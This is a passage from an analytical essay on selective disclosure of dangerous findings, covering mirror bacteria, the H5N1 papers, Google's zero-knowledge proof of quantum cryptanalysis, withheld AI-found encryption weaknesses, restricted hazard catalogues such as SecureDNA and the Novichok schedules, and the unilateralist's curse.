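Anyone worried about a careless ban has good reason to agree with Zhu that precision is needed. The UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), a note on a meeting of experts held a month after the warning, points out that people use the term "mirror life" for single molecules as well as whole organisms. A ban on everything the term covers could end useful medical research. At a 2026 panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation, likewise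 argued for clear, narrow red lines at a time when public narratives go beyond the science.

Turner also cites an essay by Alexander Titus, who writes on biotechnology policy. Titus argues that biologists have repeatedly imagined the worst and called for bans, but that the work they feared brought benefits without the disasters. That record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because some of the disasters may have been impossible and precautions may have prevented others. Safe experience with altered versions of ordinary life is also weak evidence about mirror bacteria, which natural enemies might be unable to attack.

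Other critics think the group has overestimated the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, and thinks drug-resistant pathogens are probably a worse threat. The World Health Organization is less hopeful about treatment, because most antibiotics depend on the handedness of their targets. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in nature.

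The group can't refute these doubts. Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Experiments with single mirror molecules can answer some questions about immunity, but the decisive test would be to make a mirror bacterium. The group opposes doing that without compelling evidence of safety, and it isn't clear what evidence would be enough.

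This uncertainty hardly affects the decision about mirror bacteria themselves, because forgoing them means losing only a scientific curiosity if Perrin is right and may avert an irreversible catastrophe if he is wrong. The size of the risk matters much more for mirror ribosomes, because banning them could deprive patients of useful drugs. Ellington told Ornes that mirror life was about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, but even he suggested at the National Academies workshop that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

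The doubts also bear on whether the warning was wise. Zawahiri became interested in germ weapons because his enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The 38 scientists instead stressed how hard mirror bacteria would be to make, which was less likely to attract that kind of interest. But they also described a possible threat to much of life on Earth, which headlines repeated and which the few groups that care most about the scale of destruction would notice. An article in Think Global Health acknowledged that an extremist group seeking to do as much harm as possible could pursue mirror bacteria.

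### Has anyone hostile taken an interest?

In the two years since the warning, no widely known report has described a government or terrorist group trying to turn mirror bacteria into a weapon. This is mildly reassuring at most, since outsiders learned of Zawahiri's message only by luck, more than two years after he wrote it.

As an invented example, suppose there was a 10% chance that the warning would interest an attacker and, if it did, a 5% chance that outsiders would find out within two years. Hearing nothing for two years would then lower the estimate from 10% to about 9.5%. Any other starting estimate would also barely change if outsiders were this unlikely to find out.

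An interested attacker would also have little to do yet. RAND's November report, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), still put the technology 10 to 30 years away. An attacker could spend most of that time reading other people's papers, which would look like ordinary scientific curiosity.

Adamala and colleagues suggested that governments consider monitoring purchases of some specialised mirror-image materials. This would mainly be meant to make an attempt harder, but it would also make finding no attackers stronger evidence that there are none. If monitoring exposed half of all interested attackers within two years, finding none in that time would lower the estimated chance that one exists from 10% to about 5%. Monitoring would work best if governments set it up while there are few legitimate buyers, since an unusual order is easier to notice among dozens than among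 thousands.

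## Can a danger be announced without the method?

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published 299 pages of argument because other scientists would not have believed a bare claim. People with a dangerous finding often want to publish much less. Selective disclosure means publishing that a danger exists, or part of the evidence, while withholding the method. Authors can delay publication, as programmers do when they give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw. They can redact the steps that led to a result. They can state only a conclusion and ask readers to trust them. Or they can use a cryptographic technique to prove a claim without revealing the underlying details, which Google tried in 2026.

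A delay is useful only if somebody can use the time to prepare. Redaction also requires a way to get the withheld part to the people who need it, and in 2012 the US government could not find one.

### The bird-flu papers

Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Both worked with ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped pay for the research, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments.

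Surveillance teams wanted those details, as did other flu researchers who hoped to test vaccines and drugs. The government therefore said it would work out how to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need, and the editor of *Science* said the journal's decision would depend on this.

No workable arrangement emerged for sharing the full papers only with approved applicants. Somebody would have had to hold the papers and judge applicants from dozens of countries quickly enough for the information to be useful. American export controls exempt openly published research, but a deliberately withheld method might have lost the exemption and needed a licence before it could be sent to a foreign laboratory. Freedom-of-information law might also have forced any federal agency with a copy to release it. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded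 that redaction was not viable for these two papers because public-health workers needed the information urgently.

At the end of March the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, and Fouchier's now made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board had heard more about how the results could help surveillance, and most members no longer thought the details would help an attacker much in the near future. The government had also just issued a policy for overseeing such research. But the choice had changed since December, because there was no way to share the missing parts. Redaction would have kept them from nearly everyone, so the board was in effect choosing between publishing the work and suppressing it. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

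Redaction probably would not have given much protection. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice. The board was also willing to publish the conclusion that H5N1 could become contagious between mammals, which was itself an idea hazard.

### What Google proved

Outsiders also cannot check the result of a redacted paper. Google wanted to avoid that problem when it announced an attack that needs fewer computing resources to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much of the web. Shor's method would break this cryptography, as it would RSA, on a large enough quantum computer. Defenders need to know how large that computer must be to plan their migration.

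On 31 March, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, could in a few minutes break the cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. That was about a twentieth of the qubits in earlier estimates. Part of the reduction came from better circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would run. Google withheld these circuits when it published the estimate.

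Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, had found the main improvement a year earlier and planned to publish it, as he had published similar ones before. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he recalls that this time he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He puts the chance of codebreaking quantum computers within years at between 10% and 50%. If they arrive that soon, some companies, especially hardware makers, may not have replaced their encryption in time, and details of the attack could help attackers more than defenders. The problem was also too big for the usual practice of telling a manufacturer privately and publishing after a deadline.

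Google had another reason to want outsiders to be able to check the estimate. A cryptocurrency has value only while people have confidence in it, so Babbush and Neven argue that an unsupported claim about breaking it can itself be a kind of attack. They consulted the US government, explained which parts of cryptocurrency systems quantum computers do not threaten, and supported their figures with a zero-knowledge proof. They urged other research teams to do the same.

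A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, an article from the security company Trail of Bits, gives a toy example in which a program adds two secret numbers and outputs the total. The person running it can prove that the program ran correctly and produced 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's proof, the secret input was a circuit, and the program was a simulator that tested the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stopped if any answer was wrong, and counted the resources the circuit used.

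Passing that many tests is good evidence that the circuit works. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have only about a 0.01% chance of passing them all, and Shor's method can tolerate failures rarer than that.

The proof covered a single step of the attack, called point addition. One of Google's two circuits performs this step with at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the running time. Each error-corrected qubit is made of hundreds of physical ones. The whole attack repeats the step 28 times, with about 200,000 extra gates each time, for a total of roughly 81 million. This is within the 90 million that Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) claimed in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. Their estimates that the attack would need 500,000 physical qubits and take a few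 minutes also depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof could not establish.

### A forged proof

Two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a proof that it had a better circuit than Google's, although it had no such circuit. The company had found two errors in the simulator. The simulator did not check that every operation in the secret circuit was of a valid type, so a suitably malformed operation could act as a Toffoli gate without being counted. It also allowed a circuit to erase a qubit in a way that no real quantum circuit can. Trail of Bits used both errors to forge a proof that it had a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original software accepted the proof as genuine.

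The implausible number of gates exposed this forgery, but someone intent on deception could have claimed a believable improvement and frightened cryptocurrency owners, which is the harm Babbush and Neven wanted to prevent. Google fixed the errors, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits found them only because Google had published the simulator and clear instructions for using it. Publishing the checking software therefore made Google's claims about its secret circuits more credible.

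Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs only shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. A famous laboratory may therefore gain little from one. Readers who trusted Google's researchers hardly needed the proof, and the rest had to trust complicated software instead. An unknown researcher with an alarming result would gain more.

### How the secret came out

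Google's circuits had stayed secret for two months when *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described two that nearly matched them, with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published the design and the code so that anyone could reproduce the result. Unlike Google's proof, his paper also included a general version that works on curves other than the one used by Bitcoin, though it needs about 50% more gates.

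Google's team had already published the main clue. The most resource-intensive part of point addition is a multiplication. Four months before the announcement, the team had explained how to multiply in less space, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. According to Gidney, the team knew that anybody could read its earlier papers and "put two and two together", and did not expect the secret to last the year. He compares secrets to lies, because keeping one means having to keep another. To protect the circuits, Google would have had to withhold the multiplication paper too, before it had any obvious connection with codebreaking.

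Gidney concluded that Google should simply have published. He gives three reasons to expect the same failure elsewhere:

- Announcing a solution while refusing to share it attracts attention. Few people work on quantum computing, and he thinks publicity could easily multiply the number working on one problem by a hundred. Google's paper had already led to a public contest to improve the circuits.
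- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it. The mathematician George Dantzig once solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
- A proof tells criminals and spies who has the secret, so they know whom to threaten. Gidney thinks it would be idiotic to publish one if codebreaking quantum computers already existed.

Publicity can greatly shorten the time a method stays secret. Suppose the few specialists in a field have a 5% chance each year of finding a method (an invented figure), so the average wait is about 20 years. If a hundred times as many people start looking, and each is as likely to succeed as a specialist, the average wait falls to about ten weeks. Newcomers are usually less skilled, so the real effect would be smaller. Alexei Kitaev independently proved Shor's result after hearing that factoring was possible, which is another example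 of Gidney's point about existence.

But these reasons don't show that publishing the method is safer, because an attacker can use a published method on the first day rather than after two months. Publicity, proof of existence and the risk of threats are all stronger reasons to say nothing than to publish the method. Gidney's case for openness also requires that openness help defenders in some way that the proof does not. It does so to some extent, because other researchers can check a published circuit directly and improve on it, which shows defenders how much less computing power the attack might need. In this case no quantum computer was large enough to run the circuits, so the experiment did no serious harm when the secret came out, and withholding the circuits for those two months had protected nobody.

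### The weaknesses withheld in December 2026

The next case was more serious because the attackers might not need a new machine. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the US government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries by unnamed AI companies about encryption already in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in such encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers that Anthropic had just published, and, according to both companies, are not an immediate threat to the public.

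The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. As BagheeraAltered (2026) points out in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, they also did not say which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost, or whether it needs a quantum computer. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

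Unlike Google in March, the companies offered no proof in December. A zero-knowledge proof hides the method, but the claim being proved must be stated precisely. Google was happy to publish its claim because defenders needed to know what resources an attack would require. A precise claim in December would have required naming the weakened algorithm, which the companies evidently preferred not to do.

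The NSA gave defenders fairly specific instructions. Operators should record which algorithms each system uses, look for any that the agency has not approved, and turn on post-quantum encryption wherever it is available. Where it isn't, they should use the strongest approved older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the elliptic curve P-384. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda notes that the agency even accepted a widely available combination of old and new encryption, although it had always recommended against such combinations. He took this as a sign of how rushed the agency was.

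Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027.

### How rumour filled the gap

The guidance had to tell operators what to replace, so people immediately read it for clues about what was weak. Valsorda noticed that the list of algorithms to look for included P-256, which is one of the most common elliptic curves, and a popular alternative of about the same size, but not RSA. He concluded that AI had probably found a way to break or seriously weaken these smaller curves with ordinary computers. He reasoned that a better quantum attack would hardly be a significant threat without a large advance in quantum computers, and the agency did not mention one.

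Ryan Hurst, another security engineer, read the same list "with less confidence". In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026), he points out that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so he would expect to see them with or without a new attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the smaller curves are weak, and that the agency would print this list 95% of the time if they were and 80% of the time if they weren't. Reading the list should raise the reader's 50% estimate only to about 54%.

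Two more clues appeared on 3 December. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2017 study of how often people rediscover software flaws, wrote that a "reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken, according to int08h's timeline of the week, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). Schneier did not know the details and warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. The team behind Google's Chrome browser said that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. Chrome's decision is stronger evidence than the NSA's wording because an old list of approved algorithms can't explain it. Neither clue shows how practical an attack would be.

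People also reached conflicting conclusions about RSA. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed and that people should assume the danger extends to anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin inferred that AI had probably made no progress on factoring, since the agency still accepted RSA. A company that could not yet install post-quantum signatures would want to know which of them was right, because the obvious stopgap for a weak elliptic curve is RSA.

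Some guesses went further. A LessWrong post by orthonormal (2026), *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, called the notice strong evidence that AI had found an efficient solution, at least in theory, to factoring or the elliptic-curve problem. A commenter wondered whether an intelligence agency was about to have a working quantum computer. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspected that the NSA had been exploiting the weakness for a decade and gave it up only because AI could now find it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said a day earlier that the discovery was new and valid. But it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), so its assurance would not persuade anyone who already distrusted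 the Americans.

Tsai also cites a report that coins in four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the currency's first year, were moved to more secure addresses within hours of the warning. If the owners were reacting to the warning, they took a sensible precaution without knowing what the weakness was.

The rumours probably also helped attackers a little. By 4 December a reader could combine a plausible target with Valsorda's argument that ordinary computers were enough. OpenAI's attempt to be careful also gave away a clue about which problems were promising. On 30 November *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported that the company's chief research officer had told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break encryption, and had named four fields to avoid.

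### When a bare warning is enough

Despite the confusion, most defenders could act on the December warning. They already had replacements for the old encryption and needed a reason to install them sooner. Hurst notes that he and Valsorda could both recommend a faster migration without settling their disagreement. The replacements would be worth having even if the rumours about P-256 were wrong, because quantum computers threaten the same systems.

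A warning alone is much less useful when the defence depends on the details. Health officials could not look for dangerous bird-flu mutations without knowing which ones they were. Laboratories had the same problem with the botulinum toxin whose sequence researchers withheld in 2013.

How useful a warning is without the method also depends on who receives it. The NSA has a lot to lose from harvested messages because, as Bellovin notes, some of its secrets must last 75 years. It should hurry even if an attack is expensive and rare. A small online shop has less to lose from a slow attack on its old traffic. Valsorda, though he urges haste, allows that ordinary software flaws that let attackers run their own code may still matter more than cryptography. The shop's owner can't tell how to divide time between fixing such flaws and updating cryptography without knowing the cost of an attack.

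Defenders also have to believe whoever gives the warning. Two governments and several large companies backed the December announcement. If an unknown mathematician had posted that common encryption was weak and refused to explain, hardly anyone would have replaced it. Such a person could give a proof, if the exact claim is safe to publish, or privately persuade a trusted institution. Both take time, and someone else may find the same weakness in the meantime.

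### How long a withheld method lasts

British codebreakers kept their version of RSA secret for about four years before academics, who had not been told it existed, reinvented it. Google's circuits stayed secret for two months after they were announced. Secrecy about physical weapons can hold attackers back for longer, but often because the materials are scarce. A mathematical method needs no scarce materials, so once people know it exists, anyone with the right background can look for it, and each attempt takes few resources.

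The most worrying fact about the December weaknesses is that two companies found them separately. In their statement, the companies do not say whether they found the same ones, but they stress that American laboratories are not the only ones doing AI research. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else finds a usable method. The secret would then have about a 70% chance of lasting until Chrome's deadline in March 2027 and just under a 50% chance of lasting through June, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migrations. Its chance of lasting until the end of 2030, the first deadline for important US federal systems, would be less than 1%. The 10% is invented, but the conclusion is fairly robust. Secrecy may protect organisations that move within months, but probably not those that keep to the old timetable.

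People who withhold a method should therefore decide in advance when to release it. Trail of Bits recommends publishing the technical details of a software flaw 30 days after a fix is available, because defenders can use them too and a proof cannot replace them. The December statement sets no such date, and choosing one would be hard because some equipment will still be using the old encryption in the 2030s. But if outsiders are likely to find the method long before the last of that equipment is replaced, waiting until then would mostly keep the details from defenders.

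## Can a catalogue be kept for selected readers only?

Anyone who withholds a dangerous detail still has to store it and decide who may see it. In 2012 the US government could not work out how to do this for two bird-flu papers. A catalogue is harder to restrict than a paper, because people must keep adding entries and checking them for errors. Governments and scientists have tried four main designs.

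| Design | Who can read it | Who can add to it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register with a secret and a public version | Officials read everything, the public most of it | Government departments | Invited experts, and anyone for the public part |
| Control list with deliberate gaps | Everyone | Governments that have joined the treaty | Anyone, except for what is missing |
| Database that answers queries | At most a few curators | Approved scientists | Users can test single items, but not the whole list |
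| Managed access to papers and data | Approved applicants | The authors | Approved applicants |

### Britain's two registers

The British government assesses the worst emergencies the country might face in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes an external version, the National Risk Register. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says the 2026 edition covers 95 risks. It calls the approach "transparent by default" but adds that the register leaves out some highly sensitive areas.

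The secret part seems to be fairly small. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Roger Hargreaves, the official then in charge, says the classified assessment covered about 130 risks, the overwhelming majority of which were also in the public version.

Even so, the House of Lords committee that had questioned Hargreaves reported in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021) that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily". It also reported that people who would have to respond to an emergency, including local emergency planners, volunteer groups and businesses, struggled to get the information they needed. The committee had read a restricted version of the assessment but could not discuss its contents, and gave some of its advice to ministers in private. Readers of its report therefore cannot check its criticisms against the version it read.

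The UK Government accepted many of the recommendations. The 2023 edition of the register was the first to follow the structure of the classified assessment, and the UK Government (2023) said it had left out highly sensitive information in only a few cases. Ministers later brought in outside experts to challenge the classified version too, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

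Publishing a catalogue doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct its mistakes. In its public register of 2017, the government projected up to 100 deaths from an outbreak of a new infectious disease, a category it listed separately from pandemic flu. Any epidemiologist could have objected to that figure before COVID-19.

Britain's experience is also only a partial guide to catalogues of unbuilt weapons, because the register hardly covers them. Officials look two years ahead for malicious risks and five for others, and they exclude anything below a minimum likelihood. Hargreaves told the House of Lords that the process was "not a scriptwriting meeting for a Hollywood disaster movie" and that some of the more extreme risks were better left to academics. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), a public survey, covers 26 longer-term risks, but these are gradual pressures rather than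 particular inventions. That leaves the most speculative dangers largely to university researchers, who usually have no security clearance and build their careers by publishing.

### What the chemical weapons treaty left out

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, includes lists of chemicals, called schedules. Governments must declare most work with the chemicals on the strictest list and let inspectors visit. For more than twenty years, that list omitted Novichoks, a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War.

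Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that these governments did not try to add them to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention because doing so might have exposed their intelligence sources and would have told the world about a new class of nerve agent. Novichoks were still illegal as weapons, because the treaty bans the use of any chemical to harm people through its toxicity, whether or not it is on a schedule. But the omission did affect declarations, inspections and preparation.

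Russia did not declare any Novichoks when it joined the treaty. In September 2017 the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, announced that Russia had destroyed its entire declared arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Banned Russian Toxin Used in UK Attack*. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers, and Russia denied involvement. In June 2018 a couple in a nearby town found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

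The omission could have protected the chemistry for at most about 15 years, because Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, described the agents in a book around 2008. After that, staying silent mainly avoided confirming his account. In a leaked cable, the US State Department (2009) told its diplomats to avoid any substantive discussion of the book. This probably did some good, because other publications gave conflicting accounts of what Novichoks were and outsiders could not tell which was right. Similarly, outsiders could not tell which public guess about the hydrogen bomb was right until the government sued *The Progressive*.

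But defenders could not tell either. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers searched the open literature in 2018 and found no verifiable data on how toxic the agents were, how to detect them, how to protect against them or how to treat victims. The advisers had looked into the subject in 2011 with no more success. Britain did identify the Salisbury poison, and OPCW laboratories confirmed its finding, so at least one government was prepared. The omission presumably did more harm to countries without specialised defence laboratories.

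Listing Novichoks earlier would have given inspectors a reason to ask about them and given hospitals and laboratories years to prepare. It would probably not have prevented the attack, since a government willing to break the treaty could also have lied in its declarations.

In November 2019 the treaty's member states agreed to add Novichoks to the strictest schedule, the first change to the schedules in the treaty's history, and it took effect in June 2020. The main entries cover very broad families, with hundreds of billions of possible chemicals by one estimate Kelle gives. A broad entry bans many chemicals but gives an attacker little help in choosing among them. Even so, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on any schedule.

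### A list that nobody can read

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. The MIT Media Lab points out that if the list is public, adding a newly discovered threat gives attackers both a blueprint and a credible reason to use it. SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, is meant to check orders without showing anyone the list.

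Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works. In outline:

1. The company's software cuts the order into short pieces and disguises each one.
2. Several servers scramble the disguised pieces with a secret key, without learning what the pieces are.
3. The company removes the disguise and sends the scrambled pieces to a database of dangerous sequences, which SecureDNA has scrambled with the same key.
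4. If any piece matches, the database returns a warning or a refusal.

The servers are meant to prevent guessing. If a secret list of four-digit numbers were scrambled by a method everyone knows, a thief could scramble all 10,000 possible numbers and see which results matched the list. If scrambling each number required a server that answered only ten requests a day, the same search would take up to 1,000 days. No single server holds SecureDNA's key. With five servers, for example, any three can do the scrambling together, but nothing about the key can be learned from only two.

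The system passed more than 99% of sequences in a trial on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. Every gene it would have refused was closely related to the hazard it matched. Accuracy matters more for a hidden list than a public one, because anyone investigating a false alarm would need to know which entry had triggered it.

Scientists who identify a new threat can in principle add it to the list without the people who run the servers learning what it is. Baum and colleagues write that "by design, no one" knows the whole list. But in an outside review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that a curator fills in the readable list, and that the whole system depends on trusting the foundation, which generates the key, issues the credentials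 and distributes the software. They also found a weakness in how the system limited queries, which SecureDNA has since fixed.

SecureDNA's team told the reviewers that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because most known hazards are already public. Secrecy matters for the few new hazards that are not yet widely known, and those are the ones that belong in a catalogue of future dangers.

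An unreadable list has two drawbacks that better cryptography can't remove. Outsiders can't see that an entry is wrong unless it blocks an order and the customer complains, and they can't see that an entry is missing. A hidden entry also can only block orders. Nobody will start work on a vaccine, or fund one, because of a threat they have never heard of. A query-only database can therefore apply an existing defence, but it can't give the early warning that is the main reason for publishing a catalogue.

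### Managed access

Researchers developing a defence usually need the data itself. In October 2025, a team led from Microsoft, including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. They had found that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that DNA-screening software often missed. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

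The team first told the makers of screening software and government officials in confidence. Most of the makers improved their products, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to still work. The team published only after this, and *Science* let them withhold the most sensitive data and methods. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, holds this material. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want it for, and experts review each request. The team sorted the material into tiers by hazard, arranged for its later release if the danger passes, and gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for looking after it.

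This arrangement solves some of the problems that the American government could not overcome in 2012. Someone now has the job of judging applicants, and US freedom-of-information law does not apply to a private organisation in Geneva. A compiler who wants to publish a catalogue's conclusions but restrict its evidence now has a working example.

Judging the applicants is the difficult part. Suppose 500 people apply, two of them are malicious, and the reviewers judge each applicant correctly 90% of the time. They will turn away about 50 honest researchers and still have a 19% chance of approving at least one attacker. Stricter reviewers would turn away more honest researchers. IBBIS also can't take back data once an approved reader has seen it, whereas SecureDNA can cut off a customer who asks too many questions.

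### Tests that list dangers

People who write tests of AI models' dangerous knowledge have an extra reason to restrict access to their catalogues, because a model trained on the questions may score well with little understanding of the subject.

The best-known public test, WMDP, limits what it gives away to attackers by not asking about the most dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, such as background that leads up to it. Li, Pan and colleagues removed questions that experts considered too sensitive and published the rest so that developers could practise removing such knowledge from models. The test therefore measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. A model could know the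 background but lack the dangerous part, and its score would not show the difference.

Newer tests often contain more direct questions, which their developers keep private. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio and its partners introduced in 2025, has 322 questions about solving practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists answered about 22% correctly on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored almost 44%. SecureBio published those results, so governments could see that models had become useful in the laboratory, but it shared the questions only with selected organisations. This secrecy is only partial, because a tester who puts a question to a company's model normally sends it to the company's computers.

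Governments can also help others spot discussion of a secret without revealing the secret itself. In 2025 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern building a nuclear bomb. The agency wrote the list for engineers without access to weapon designs, and Anthropic used it to build a filter. The filter's users don't need to know why each sign is suspicious, but they can't easily tell whether an important one is missing.

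### The price of compartments

All these arrangements rely on compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part of a secret that they need. This limits the damage from any one leak. If ten people each have a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. Giving each person a different tenth of the catalogue doesn't change that figure, but each leak reveals only that tenth instead of the whole catalogue.

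Restricting access means that fewer people can notice mistakes, as in the botulinum alarm of 2013, and that scientists repeat each other's failures, as they did in the early nuclear programme. Keeping people ignorant can also be dangerous. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that during the war the Army had not told staff at the Oak Ridge uranium plant what they were handling. The staff stored the material in ways that could have caused a serious accident, until scientists from Los Alamos insisted on explaining the danger to them.

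Compartments also offer little protection against people with authorized access. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom the Manhattan Project had cleared, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb he was helping to design. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of specialist a committee would have approved as a reader of the catalogue.

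### The unilateralist's curse

A secret can also get out because someone honestly believes it should. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises whenever several people can each take a step that affects everyone without needing the others' permission.

Suppose that publishing a catalogue entry would do more harm than good, and that ten people have read it. Each weighs the matter carefully, but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that any one reader stays silent is 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that someone publishes is therefore

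1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

| Readers | Each has a 10% chance of error | Each has a 2% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% |

The catalogue can be published even if no reader is malicious or unusually foolish, because the outcome depends on whichever reader most overestimates the benefits of publishing. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be whoever most overestimates the item's value. Choosing better readers helps, but adding more of them can easily cancel the gain. Fifty readers who each have a 2% chance of wrongly publishing are about as likely to release the catalogue as ten who each have a 10% chance.

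The calculation assumes that the readers err independently. If they all rely on the same misleading memo, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication will be closer to 10%. Discussion among the readers helps even more, because they can correct the memo. The mirror-bacteria group kept its worry fairly quiet while its members discussed it. If 38 readers had judged independently, each with a 10% chance of error, at least one would almost certainly have gone public.

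Voting is a more formal remedy. If the ten readers agree to publish only when at least six are in favour, the chance of a wrong publication falls from 65% to about one in 7,000. Requiring everyone to agree would make a wrong publication even less likely, but when publication would do good and each reader has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that somebody blocks it. A majority rule protects against both mistakes. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that even without a formal vote, a person in this position should lean towards what the group would decide.

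Readers can vote only if they know who the other readers are, which strict compartmentalisation may hide from them. An analyst who thinks nobody else has seen an idea has nobody to consult and will not see the decision as shared. Keepers of a secret catalogue should at least tell every reader that others exist and give them a confidential way to argue for publication, because otherwise a reader who thinks the secrecy is a mistake can only keep quiet or leak.

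### A reader that forgets

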